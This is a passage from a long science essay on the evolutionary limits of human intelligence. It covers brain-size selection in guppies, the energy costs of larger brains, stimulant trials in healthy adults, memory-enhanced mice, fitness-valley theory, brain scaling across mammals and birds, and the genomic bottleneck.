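The larger brains helped with some tasks. The researchers trained females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols, and those with large brains learned the task better (*P* = 0.006). Healy and Rowe suggested that the fish might have differed in appetite or in how much they liked one of the cards. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013), the researchers replied that every fish had eaten every day and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no such difference. Large-brained males later learned a maze faster when the reward was access to females. But when *Brain size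 does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a problem in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size made no difference to how they approached it.

The 2015 experiments examined how large-brained fish coped with smaller guts. The large-brained fish ate no more than the others and digested their food no better, but the digestion test used only 12 pooled samples and could have missed a modest difference. Large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks (*P* = 0.033). Males showed no such effect, and by two years of age fish from both kinds of line were the same size. The result in females resembles the pattern Kuzawa and colleagues found in children, but in the fish the researchers had deliberately changed brain size.

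Losing 19% of offspring for a 9% difference in brain size is a very large loss, but it probably overstates what a wild guppy would lose. The researchers had bred one line for larger brains and the other for smaller ones, so the loss relative to an ordinary guppy was presumably smaller. Guppies in a laboratory tank also have few chances to benefit from being clever. *The quick are the dead* notes that large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones when they lived with predators. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports no such benefit for males. In a river full of predators, a somewhat larger brain could therefore be a net benefit to females but a burden to males.

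Other researchers have bred fruit flies for learning ability without measuring their brains. They test many flies, breed the best learners together and repeat this over generations. *The quick are the dead* summarizes the results: flies bred for better learning had shorter lives, and their larvae competed less well. Flies bred for better long-term memory were less able to survive drying out.

The loss of competitive ability may have little to do with learning, because strong selection on almost any single trait might cause it. *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete* reports that fruit flies also became worse competitors when researchers selected them for fast development or for resistance to disease and parasites.

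Results from other animals vary. Male worms bred to learn smells better were less active and died sooner, but they fathered more offspring. *What are the costs of learning?* found no loss of lifespan, fat reserves or fertility in parasitic wasps bred for fast learning. However, the wasps' advantage faded after selection stopped, which suggests a small disadvantage that the other measurements missed. The wasps also lived in comfortable conditions, where needing more energy might do no harm. The experiments support the Algernon argument as a tendency. The harm ranged from severe in the guppies to barely detectable in the wasps, so a large gain in ability does not have to bring a large loss of fitness.

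### The price of 10% more brain

An adult human brain that was 10% larger would have about 130 grams more tissue. At 11.2 watts per kilogram, this tissue would use about 30 kcal a day. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel's rule gives a higher estimate of about 52 kcal a day for the 8.6 billion extra neurons. The extra 30 to 50 kcal would be 1 to 2% of a 2,500 kcal daily diet.

The burden would be greater in childhood. When the brain's share of a child's energy use peaks at 43%, a brain 10% larger would raise the child's total needs by about 4%. For a child who needs 1,400 kcal a day, that is an extra 60 kcal, which is more than the extra energy the adult would need and must come from a much smaller daily supply.

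On the raw diet in the feeding formula, a 65-kilogram primate takes in about 230 kcal an hour, so the adult would have to feed for another 8 to 14 minutes a day to get the extra energy. Selection can act on very small differences. If food was so limited that using 1 to 2% more energy on the brain meant having 1 to 2% fewer surviving children, selection against the larger brain would be about as strong as the selection that spread the *CCR5-Δ32* variant in Europe. Today half a slice of bread would supply the extra energy, and needing it would not affect how many children most people in rich countries have.

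Ten percent of brain volume is also roughly one standard deviation, or at most six IQ points by the earlier figures. If human brains stopped growing because the drawbacks balanced the benefits, those six points raised a forager's fitness by no more than the extra tissue lowered it. That limit would be 1 to 2% if energy use were the only drawback. If the extra tissue also lowered fitness through birth and childhood, the six points could have been worth more and still not have evolved.

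### Which costs remain

Cheap food, caesareans and modern medicine have made a large brain much less of a burden, though caesareans carry risks and many women have no access to them. But a brain that took longer to grow would still delay adulthood and give parents more years of work. People might accept that to have a more capable child, even if natural selection would not favor such a brain.

If the demands of energy, childbirth and childhood stopped brain growth, removing them would allow a large gain in average intelligence, though the new average would still be within the present human range. At six IQ points per 10% increase in brain size, a brain 50% larger would raise average IQ by 30 points at most, to 130. It would need 150 to 260 kcal more a day, and if the newborn's brain grew in proportion, the baby's head would be 14% wider. This estimate assumes that the link between size and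 ability holds far beyond the brain sizes researchers have studied, and nobody knows whether it does.

Given a correlation of 0.4 between brain size and ability, people with an IQ of 130 should have brains about 8% larger than average, which at the same rates would use some 25 to 40 kcal more a day. Most of their advantage must come from differences other than size, such as how their neurons connect or how well those neurons work. The demands of growing and feeding a larger brain can explain why human brains are not larger, but they explain much less well why the average brain does not work as well as the best brains of about the same size.

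## Trade-offs between one mental ability and another

The average brain may not work as well as the best ones because a change that improves one mental ability can harm another. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued this in 2011, in reply to scientists who had compared drugs for memory and concentration to education and good health habits. Memory and attention, unlike schooling, are products of natural selection, so Hills and Hertwig applied the Algernon argument to them and described the drawbacks they would expect from improving them.

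Some drawbacks of enhancing a mental ability should appear within a single task. Focus helps up to a point and then hurts, so performance plotted against the dose of a drug that increases focus would form an upside-down U. Other drawbacks should appear as harm to different abilities. For instance, a very detailed memory might make it harder to see what the details have in common.

### How long to persist

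Hills and Hertwig derived the inverted U from the problem of when to stop one activity and start another. Suppose a forager who has picked berries for *t* minutes has gathered a share *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) of the bush's crop, and the next bush is *T* = 5 minutes away. The average harvest is *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*) bushes per minute. It is highest when

*F*′(*t*) = *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*)

which means that the forager should leave when the bush yields berries no faster than the average for the whole trip. With these numbers, which Hills and Hertwig used for seconds of attention, the best time to leave is after 2.9 minutes. Leaving after one minute reduces the harvest by 28%, and staying for ten reduces it by 36%. A drug that makes people persist longer would therefore help those who give up too soon and harm those who already stay about long enough.

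But a forager with the best amount of persistence could still benefit from greater ability. One who picked twice as fast would gather about 25% more per minute, and would do best by leaving each bush sooner. An inverted U shows that one trait is already set about right, but some other change might still help everybody.

### Stimulants in healthy people

Hills and Hertwig cited a trial in which modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs, and another in which amphetamine helped weak performers on a word-association test but made strong ones worse. Both drugs increase dopamine, a chemical messenger, which might explain the pattern. The review *Dynamic Network Connectivity* reports that the response of neurons in the macaque prefrontal cortex to dopamine follows an inverted U, peaking at a moderate level and falling off on either side. If people who struggle to hold information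 in mind while using it had too little dopamine, and people who do this well had about the right amount, a drug that raised dopamine would help the first group and harm the second.

On average, stimulants do little for healthy people's mental performance. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies of adults who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations, equivalent to about three points on the IQ scale, and modafinil by 0.12, or about two points. Dextroamphetamine had no effect.

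The most striking evidence that these drugs harm good performers comes from *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023), in which 40 adults took a placebo and each of the same three drugs on different days. They had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack with a weight limit. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem. But on all three drugs, each move added less value, and the final selections were worth slightly less. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. Random error alone would pull high scorers towards the average, but not below it.

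Even so, working memory and other standard test scores did not predict whom the drugs would harm in that experiment. Other results are mixed:

- Tan, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropharmacology of language*, found that methylphenidate changed the brain's response to misleading sentences most in people with poor working memory. This was an exploratory analysis, and a larger brain response is not the same as better understanding.
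- *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* reports a benefit for people who began badly, but the difference between them and better performers fell short of statistical significance.
- Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, used brain scans to measure how fast 100 people made dopamine. Methylphenidate improved learning on average. If anything, one component of learning gained more in people who already made more dopamine, which is the reverse of what a simple inverted U predicts.

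The proposed link between dopamine and working memory is also doubtful. Van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues (2023) found no link between working memory capacity and the striatum's capacity to synthesize dopamine. The inverted U, in which performance is best at a moderate dopamine level, probably holds for some drugs and some tasks, but a person's working memory is a poor guide to whether their dopamine is above or below that level.

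### Why the loss should exceed the gain

Improving one mental ability can weaken another when both depend on the same limited brain tissue. Suppose two equally important abilities share 100 units of tissue, and each performs in proportion to the square root of its share. An even split gives each a score of 7.07. Moving ten units from the second to the first raises the first by 0.67 and lowers the second by 0.75. Hills and Hertwig point out that losses must outweigh gains in some such way wherever selection has settled on an optimum, since otherwise the population would keep evolving.

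Near the optimum, however, the net loss is tiny. In this example the combined score falls by only 0.5%, and someone who valued the first ability twice as much as the second would gain substantially overall. This kind of trade-off could stop evolution from making the change without giving a modern person much reason to refuse it.

Few drug trials test for losses across a wide range of abilities. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020) tested memory, reasoning, speed, creativity and attention in 48 men. A day after learning a list of 72 words, men who had taken methylphenidate remembered about 21, compared with 14 after a placebo. Caffeine shortened reaction times, and modafinil had no clear effect. The trial found no losses in other abilities, but with only 16 men per drug, it could easily have missed modest ones.

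### Mice with better memories

The "Doogie" mice, mentioned earlier for their sensitivity to pain, have extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of the NMDA receptor. This receptor lets calcium into a neuron when a signal arrives while the neuron is already active, and the calcium sets off changes that strengthen the connection. Zhuo (2009), in *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain*, explains that the current through receptors with NR2B fades three to four times more slowly than through receptors with NR2A, which become more common as the brain matures. The mice were better at finding a hidden platform in a pool and learned faster that a former danger had passed. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, improved memory in rats the same way.

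Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, found that the mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to inflammation. Joe Tsien, who led the team that created the mice, told a reporter he was not convinced they felt more pain (Weiss, 2001, *Analgesics for Algernon*). Later experiments from Zhuo's laboratory, which had also done the pain study, make the effect more believable. In ordinary animals, lasting inflammation increased NR2B in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in pain, and blocking NR2B there reduced their sensitivity to pain.

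The pain may still be due more to imprecise genetic engineering than to a trade-off between memory and comfort. The added genes were active in much of the forebrain, including regions that process pain. Extra NR2B only in the regions needed for memory might not have caused the pain, although evolution might have needed further mutations to confine it to those regions.

*Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) lists 47 lines of mice with better memories, so changing a single gene can often raise a mouse's score on a memory test. Some of these mice became less flexible. Those without the protein FKBP12 in the brain had stronger memories of places where they had received shocks, but they had trouble learning a platform's new location after researchers moved it. That fits Hills and Hertwig's account, because a strong memory may be hard to revise.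 But mice that lost the enzyme Cdk5 as adults improved at both kinds of task, so better memory does not have to make mice less flexible. Researchers tested most of the lines on only a few tasks, and Lee warns that others may have unnoticed side effects.

An overactive version of the receptor can do severe damage in people. *GRIN2B-related neurodevelopmental disorders* (Xie, Kessi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 people with variants that increase the activity of receptors containing NR2B, and all had developmental delay or intellectual disability. These variants alter the receptor itself, whereas the mice had more of the normal receptor. Doctors also find such patients because they are ill, so a harmless or helpful variant would be unlikely to appear in the sample.

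### Unusual memories in people and chimpanzees

One of Hills and Hertwig's human examples is too weak to support their argument. They accepted a 2006 claim by Gregory Cochran and two colleagues that selection had raised the average IQ of Ashkenazi Jews by 10 to 15 points and, as a side effect, had made Tay-Sachs and related inherited diseases more common. Geneticists have a simpler explanation for the diseases. Ashkenazi Jews descend largely from a medieval population of a few hundred people, and harmful variants can become common by chance in a group that small.

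Nobody has shown that people with one copy of these variants have higher IQs, and the size of the supposed IQ difference is disputed. The variants are also too rare to explain it. About one Ashkenazi Jew in 30 carries a Tay-Sachs variant, so even if carriers gained ten points each, the group's average would rise by only a third of a point. Including the related diseases would bring the total to one or two points.

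Hills and Hertwig also cite Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed unlimited to the psychologist Alexander Luria. Shereshevskii had trouble recognizing faces because each change of expression looked new to him. He is a single case, and larger studies of people with exceptional memories don't show the same pattern. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have studied people who can remember what they did on almost any date in their adult lives. The first, Jill Price, described her memory as an exhausting burden. But in a 2012 study, 11 such people did about as well as others on most standard memory tests, and a 2013 study found that people with this ability were just as prone to false memories as anyone else. Many had obsessive habits, which may be a drawback or may be how they keep their memories fresh. Their exceptional memory is narrow and doesn't seem to weaken their other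 mental abilities much.

Chimpanzees once seemed to offer a clearer example, but practice can explain the result. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed a young chimpanzee named Ayumu five numerals for about a fifth of a second before covering them. He touched their positions in the right order about 80% of the time, while university students managed about 40%. Matsuzawa suggested that human ancestors lost this kind of memory as they gained language. But Ayumu had practised extensively and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task until they matched Ayumu's accuracy. If people can do this with practice, our ancestors did not lose the ability when they gained language.

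### Why abilities rise together

People who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others, and *g* reflects this pattern. This is the most serious objection to Hills and Hertwig's account, because if mental abilities competed for the same brain, people who were good at one thing should tend to be bad at others.

The biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained in 1986 how a trade-off can exist without producing a negative correlation. Families that spend more on their houses often spend more on their cars too, although every family has to choose how to divide its income. The rich can afford more of both. In the same way, suppose four people divide some resource in the brain between two abilities:

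| Person | Total | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 36 | 44 |
| B | 80 | 44 | 36 |
| C | 120 | 54 | 66 |
| D | 120 | 66 | 54 |

For each person, one more unit of the first ability means one less of the second. Yet across the four, the abilities have a correlation of +0.59, because the totals differ more than the ways of dividing them. If everyone had a total of 100 and divided it in the same proportions, the correlation would be −1. In general, for abilities *x* and *y*,

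cov(*x*, *y*) = ¼[var(*x* + *y*) − var(*x* − *y*)]

so the correlation is positive whenever people vary more in their totals than in the difference between their two abilities.

Positive correlations therefore do not rule out trade-offs. Researchers also cannot reveal a trade-off by subtracting each person's average score and correlating what is left. With two tests, the remainders are always exact opposites, whether or not the abilities compete. A better method is to change how a single brain divides its resources and see which abilities get worse. Researchers attempt roughly this in the drug trials and mouse experiments, and they have found some losses, but not consistently.

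Van Noordwijk and de Jong's reply assumes that some people have more to divide than others, which also weakens the trade-off as an explanation of why humans are not smarter. D is better than A at both abilities, and the way A divides 80 units does not explain why A has 80 rather than 120. Something else must limit the total, perhaps the energy that brains use or some harm that mental tests do not detect.

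Hills thinks that most people are already near the best balance. In Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter*, he said that the gains of the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, were mostly in the lower half of the population. But Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz reported in 2011 that scores among the top 5% of American students had risen at a similar rate. Some of that rise may reflect familiarity with tests, but it gives no sign that bright people had reached a peak.

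Trade-offs between mental abilities probably limit particular skills. A mind cannot be both as persistent and as quick to change course as possible, and brain tissue that specializes in one task is less available for others. But these trade-offs explain the average level of general ability much less well. People with an IQ of 130 are usually above average in reasoning, vocabulary, memory and speed alike, so the average person could improve a great deal at all of them before conflicts between them prevented further gains.

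## How evolution gets stuck, and how growth limits the redesign of brains

Evolution might have been unable to reach a better brain that would have raised our ancestors' fitness, because selection usually removes harmful mutations, including any that would have been the first step towards that brain.

### Climbing one mutation at a time

Suppose five mutations to a gene each increase fitness by an amount that doesn't depend on which of the others are present. The fitness landscape then has a single peak, and a population can reach it by acquiring the mutations in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders.

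Mutations often interact, so that the same mutation helps in some genetic backgrounds and does harm in others. Geneticists call this sign epistasis, and it blocks some of the routes evolution could take. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a gene that protects the bacterium *E. coli* from an antibiotic. Daniel Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations of five mutations that together made the bacteria highly resistant. Resistance rose at every step in only 18 of the 120 orders in which the mutations could be added.

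A population is stuck only when every available step lowers its fitness, so eighteen open routes are still plenty. Leaving aside mutations that have no effect, a fitness landscape can have a second peak only if it contains at least one pair of mutations that are each harmful without the other.

### A valley two genes wide

Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, analysed the simplest case, in which two new variants, *A* and *B*, are harmful separately and useful together. Here is an example with numbers:

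| Genotype | Fitness |
|---|---|
| *ab* (everyone at the start) | 1.00 |
| *Ab* | 0.99 |
| *aB* | 0.99 |
| *AB* | 1.05 |

Suppose the population has 10,000 members, each with one copy of each gene, and *A* and *B* each arise by mutation in one birth in a million.

*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) gives a method for roughly estimating the waiting time when parents do not mix their genes, as in many microbes. A new *A* mutant appears about once in 100 generations. Its descendants usually die out quickly, but about one lineage in 100 grows to 100 carriers, where the 1% disadvantage stops further growth. That lineage lasts for about 100 generations, so *B* has 100 × 100 = 10,000 chances to arise in it, and the probability that it does is about 1%. The first *AB* individual then has about a 5% chance of founding a lasting lineage,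 because most new mutants, including useful ones, die out by chance.

Multiplying 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 gives a probability of 5 in 100 million per generation. The expected wait is 20 million generations, or nearly 600 million years. Including lineages that begin with *B* would roughly halve the wait.

Human parents do mix their genes, which makes this valley far harder to cross. If an *AB* individual mates with an *ab* one, and the genes are on different chromosomes, half of the offspring inherit one variant without the other. Let *y* be the share of the population that carries *B*. Variant *A* raises its carriers' average fitness only if 0.06*y* > 0.01(1 − *y*), which requires *y* > 1/7. The same is true of *B*, so neither variant can spread until chance has made the other common.

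According to Weissman, Feldman and Fisher's analysis, this lengthens the wait by a factor of roughly e^(*Nδ*²/*s*), where *N* is the population size, *δ* the loss from one variant alone and *s* the gain from both. In the example the factor is e²⁰, or about 500 million. The formula leaves out constants, so the exact figure means little, but such a population would in practice never cross. The wait would be even longer in a larger population, because chance changes the frequency of variants more slowly there.

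A shallow valley is much less of a barrier. If each variant alone lowered fitness by 0.01% instead of 1%, the wait would be about 450,000 generations, or 13 million years, with or without mixing. That is still too long for one particular pair to have spread during the two million years of human brain growth. But if a hundred such pairs existed, the population would acquire one about every 130,000 years. Valleys can therefore explain a missing improvement only if they were deep or if very few combinations would have worked.

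### Are there dead ends in thousands of dimensions?

Sewall Wright, who introduced the landscape picture, expected real landscapes to have countless peaks. The geneticist Ronald Fisher disagreed in a 1931 letter (recounted in Krug and Oros 2023, *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*). A point is a peak only if every direction from it leads down, and with enough directions, at least one is likely to lead up. If each of 1,000 possible mutations had an independent, even chance of being helpful or harmful, the probability that all were harmful would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

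But the directions are not independent. In a population that is already well adapted, most mutations are harmful. Even if each genotype's fitness were completely random, peaks would be far more common than Fisher's reasoning implies. A sequence of 1,000 DNA letters has 3,000 neighbours, because each letter has three alternatives. The sequence and its neighbours are all equally likely to be the fittest of the group, so the chance that the sequence is a peak is 1 in 3,001. With 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, the landscape would have an astronomical number of peaks.

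Researchers can now measure small landscapes directly. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues measured the fitness of more than 260,000 versions of a bacterial enzyme. They found 514 peaks, but many uphill routes led to the highest ones. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports between 2,154 and 2,453 peaks in each of three landscapes for the short DNA sites where proteins attach to control genes. In each landscape, at most 199 peaks were higher than the natural sequence.

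Krug and Oros cite a more extreme case, the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original Covid virus from that of the Omicron variant. These mutations could be acquired in 1.3 trillion different orders, but none of those orders increases the protein's binding strength at every step. The virus acquired all 15 anyway, presumably because some of them helped in other ways, such as evading antibodies. A mutation that weakens one useful property may therefore not reduce fitness overall.

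So Wright was correct that there are many peaks, but a population may still be able to reach a high one. Srivastava and colleagues describe theoretical landscapes with only one peak, where the uphill path is so long that a population taking one step a second would need more time than has passed since the Big Bang. Nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature. The landscapes measured so far all involve short stretches of DNA or single proteins in microbes and viruses, and nobody has measured one for a brain.

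### Humphrey's way off a lesser peak

A population at a low peak might escape if something first made it worse off. Nicholas Humphrey, in *The Deformed Transformed*, compares the species to a balloon resting in a hollow of a ceiling. If a gust pulls the balloon down, it may rise into a higher hollow. In Humphrey's version, a mutation removes some inherited ability, people who lack it have to invent a substitute, and the substitute brings benefits the old ability never did. He credits the idea to Nehemiah Grew, who wrote in 1701 that if humans had been giants, they would have relied on strength and invented fewer machines.

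Humphrey's main example is memory. Donald Farrer trained three chimpanzees to look at a sample picture and touch the matching one in a row below it. When Farrer hid the sample, they still chose correctly at least 90% of the time, so they had memorized the answer for each row instead of learning the rule. Humphrey suggests that our ancestors had similar memories and therefore little reason to look for rules. In his account, those who lost this kind of memory had to think in categories, which helped them solve new problems and prepared the way for language.

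The weakness in this idea is that people can copy one another. Humphrey also suggests that hairless people invented fire-making because they were cold, but their hairy neighbours could have sat by the same fires. Once an invention spreads, the fittest people are those who have both the invention and the old ability. Losing the old ability would then be a handicap again, unless keeping it was itself a burden. The evidence that humans lost a better memory is also weak, since people who practised matched the chimpanzee Ayumu.

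Humphrey extends the argument to intelligence. He suggests that very clever people can solve problems alone and so miss the benefits of asking for help and working in a team. If this lowered their fitness, selection would have kept average intelligence down. His evidence is mostly anecdotes, such as one about a Connecticut police department that rejected an applicant for having an IQ of 125. But in 2019 Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos reported experiments in which groups with higher intelligence scores cooperated more in repeated games where each player could gain by cheating. This makes Humphrey's suggestion less plausible, though the players lived in a modern society and foragers may have behaved differently.

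A population can also leave a peak without losing fitness if conditions change so that it is no longer a peak. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* describes how random differences between genetically identical individuals can help a population cross a fitness valley faster.

### Small steps towards higher intelligence exist

No fitness valley separates the average person from someone with an IQ of 130, even if one separates humans from a radically different brain. The genetic variants that make the difference are already in the population, and each has a small effect. In 2008 William Hill, Michael Goddard and Peter Visscher concluded that most genetic variation in complex traits is additive.

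Very small changes in the frequency of existing variants would be enough to raise average IQ substantially. Suppose 10,000 variants raise IQ by equal amounts, each has a frequency of 50%, and heritability is one half. An average person then has 10,000 of the 20,000 possible favourable copies, and each copy adds 0.15 points. If every variant's frequency rose to 51%, the average person would have 200 more favourable copies, and average IQ would rise by 30 points. Real variants differ in effect and many are rare, so the actual changes would have to be larger, but each could still happen gradually.

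Hill and colleagues also showed that genes can interact strongly and still produce mostly additive variation, especially when many variants are rare. Their effects might therefore stop adding up in combinations far outside the present range. That would allow for a limit at some much higher level, but not at the present average.

The better explanation is that humans may be at a peak of fitness without being at a peak of intelligence. Imagine ten variants that each add one unit of intelligence, and suppose fitness is highest at five units because the disadvantages grow with each unit. Each of the 252 combinations of five variants is then a fitness peak, because adding or removing a variant lowers fitness. Srivastava and colleagues note that additive traits can produce such landscapes with many peaks. But all 252 peaks have the same middling intelligence, and adding one more variant to any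 of them would raise it.

A fitness valley therefore cannot explain why average human intelligence stopped at its present level. Either each small increase in intelligence added too little fitness, or selection was too weak to act on it. A local optimum could still explain why brains did not evolve a different basic design, depending on how brains grow.

### Brain regions that grow together

If evolution could enlarge one part of the brain only by enlarging all of it, many useful designs would be out of reach. In 1995 Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared the sizes of brain regions in 131 species of mammals. A single factor, closely related to total brain size, accounted for more than 96% of the variation in those sizes. The regions that deal with smell were the main exception.

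They explained the pattern by the order in which regions form. Neurons come from precursor cells that divide repeatedly, and brain regions stop making neurons in much the same order in all the mammals they examined. Suppose the precursors of one region double 10 times and those of another 20 times. If the whole schedule lasts 10% longer, the first region gets one more doubling and becomes twice as large, while the second gets two more and becomes four times as large. The cortex forms late, so it grows disproportionately whenever the whole brain grows. On this view, selection for almost any ability could have enlarged the human cortex, but it could not have enlarged the useful part alone.

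Robert Barton and Paul Harvey replied in 2000 that regions can also evolve separately. The cortex is about five times larger in primates than in insect-eating mammals such as shrews and hedgehogs, even after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. They also found that strongly connected regions tended to change size together, independently of other regions. Such differences can exist even when a single factor accounts for 96% of the variation, because the species ranged from shrews to humans, and across such a wide range differences in total brain size are much larger than the others.

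Genetic evidence supports Barton and Harvey. In a 2012 study of more than 10,000 mice, Reinmar Hager and colleagues reported that different places in the genome affected the sizes of seven brain regions, and that the sizes were only weakly correlated. This variation allows evolution to change regions separately. Linked growth makes some changes easier than others, but it does not seem strong enough to have prevented a better-proportioned human brain.

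### A brain that grew without direct selection

Development can also change where evolution stops. Suppose the fittest animal would have three units of brain and one of gut, but its embryo always grows equal amounts of both. If fitness falls with the square of the distance from each ideal, evolution will stop at two units of each. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe development as marking out a path across the fitness landscape. The population stops at the highest point on the path, which may be well below the summit. A change in how the animal grows can move that point even if the landscape stays the same.

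*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024) describes a model in which brains reach human size although selection never acts on brain size directly. A female's fertility at each age depends on how many mature ovarian follicles she has, the small sacs that release eggs. Follicles need a lot of energy, and a female who grows a large brain when young learns more skills, obtains more food as an adult and can maintain more follicles later. The same genes therefore lead to both large brains and higher fertility later in life, so selection for fertility enlarges the brain. As in the earlier version of the model, the brain enlarges this way only if food is hard to get and learning keeps bringing benefits.

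González-Forero gave a million simulated females random instructions for growth, under the conditions that best reproduce *Homo sapiens*, and none developed a brain and body of hominin size. Development alone was therefore not enough to produce them. The starting point also mattered, because under the same conditions, populations whose ancestors had small bodies could end up with hardly any brain. Two lineages under the same selection could therefore evolve very different brains, and more time would not necessarily make those brains more alike.

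But "direct" selection has the same narrow meaning here as in Lande's equation, so it excludes any benefit a larger brain has through increasing the number of follicles. The model keeps survival constant and makes fertility depend only on follicles, so a larger brain has no other way to affect fitness. In ordinary language, the simulated brains grew because they helped females find food. If cleverness also helped real people escape predators or attract mates, selection would have acted on it directly too. The model implies that brain growth could stop if its link with fertility disappeared, even if intelligence remained just as useful.

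### What birds did differently

Some birds pack neurons more densely than monkeys do, which suggests that the primate brain is not the best that neurons allow. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species. A macaw's brain weighs about 20 grams and a macaque monkey's almost 90. Yet the macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium, which corresponds to the cortex, while the macaque has about 1.7 billion in its cortex.

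Across the whole brain, macaws and ravens have about 150 million neurons per gram, compared with roughly 70 million in macaques and 60 million in people. At the macaw's density, a human brain of 1,350 grams would have about 200 billion neurons instead of 86 billion. Bird neurons may also use less energy. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a pigeon neuron uses about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian neuron.

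These small brains work well. Can Kabadayi and colleagues reported in 2016 that ravens did as well as great apes on a test of self-control. To pass, the animal has to reach food inside a transparent tube through the open end instead of pecking or grabbing at the side. This is only one task, and nobody has shown that a macaw or a raven equals an ape in general intelligence.

So the primate brain is not the best possible in neurons per gram, and probably not in neurons per calorie. It is less clear whether it is also worse than the bird brain in intelligence per gram. Larger neurons can have more connections, and a human-sized brain needs longer connections than a macaw's, so it might not be possible to keep the bird's neuron density at that size. Because extra weight makes flying harder, birds also had a reason to evolve compact brains that did not apply to apes. Primates may have been unable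 to evolve the bird design, or it may not have suited them.

Primates evolved an improvement of their own. In most rodents, larger brains have larger, less densely packed neurons, whereas larger primate brains pack neurons almost as densely as smaller ones. Suzana Herculano-Houzel has calculated that a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human's would weigh about 35 kilograms. Someone who had studied only rodents might have mistaken their scaling rule for a law of all nervous tissue.

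### Simple mutations with large effects

Some changes to the human brain needed very few mutations. After our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, part of one gene was copied. A single DNA letter in the copy, *ARHGAP11B*, later changed, which let it make the precursor cells of the cortex divide more. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys that normally lack it, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. Lei Xing and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice with the gene kept a larger cortex as adults and did better on a test of flexible memory.

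These experiments suggest that some other simple change might have a large effect. But each person is born with about 70 new mutations, and about eight billion people are alive, so nearly every change to a single DNA letter that is compatible with life has probably occurred in dozens of living people. If one such change made people far more intelligent than anyone else, somebody might have noticed. A mutation that added ten IQ points could easily go unnoticed, however, and duplications like the one that produced *ARHGAP11B* are rarer and more varied than changes to single letters.

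### What evolution could not easily replace

Some features of the brain are so basic to animal life that no series of small changes is likely to remove them. Every brain grows from a single egg, and the embryo has to stay alive throughout, so evolution can't take a brain apart, replace a component and test it the way an engineer can with a machine that is switched off. It can only alter how an embryo grows, and each altered embryo has to become an animal that survives and reproduces.

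Old layouts therefore persist. The nerve that controls most of the muscles of the voice box runs from the brain down into the chest, loops around a large artery and climbs back up the neck. In fish-like ancestors this route was direct. As necks grew longer, so did the nerve, and in a giraffe the detour is several metres. Lengthening the nerve slightly was always easy, but rerouting it would require a major change in how the embryo forms. The brain may contain similar relics, but they are harder to recognize because nobody knows fully what an efficient brain would look like.

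Genes also cannot specify a brain connection by connection. The human genome has about three billion DNA letters, which can store about six billion bits. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and specifying which of 86 billion neurons each one targets would take about 36 bits per connection, or 3.6 quadrillion bits in total. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. Genes have to supply general rules for growth, and experience has to shape many of the details.

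As a result, a child cannot inherit what its parents' brains have learned. Each person spends years acquiring a language and the basic facts of the world, and most of that knowledge disappears at death unless the person has taught it or written it down. By contrast, an engineer can copy every connection of a trained artificial network to another machine in minutes.

Finally, brains are made of living cells, which have to feed themselves, remove their own waste and build their own wiring, and which send signals slowly compared with electronics. Once animals think with neurons, no series of useful intermediate steps leads to thinking with anything else.

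## Weak selection, small populations and limited time

Genetic variants that slightly raise intelligence exist, but selection may have been too weak to spread them. Chance can determine whether a variant with a slight advantage persists or is lost, and even a variant that selection favours may take hundreds of thousands of years to become common.

### Genetic drift and the drift barrier

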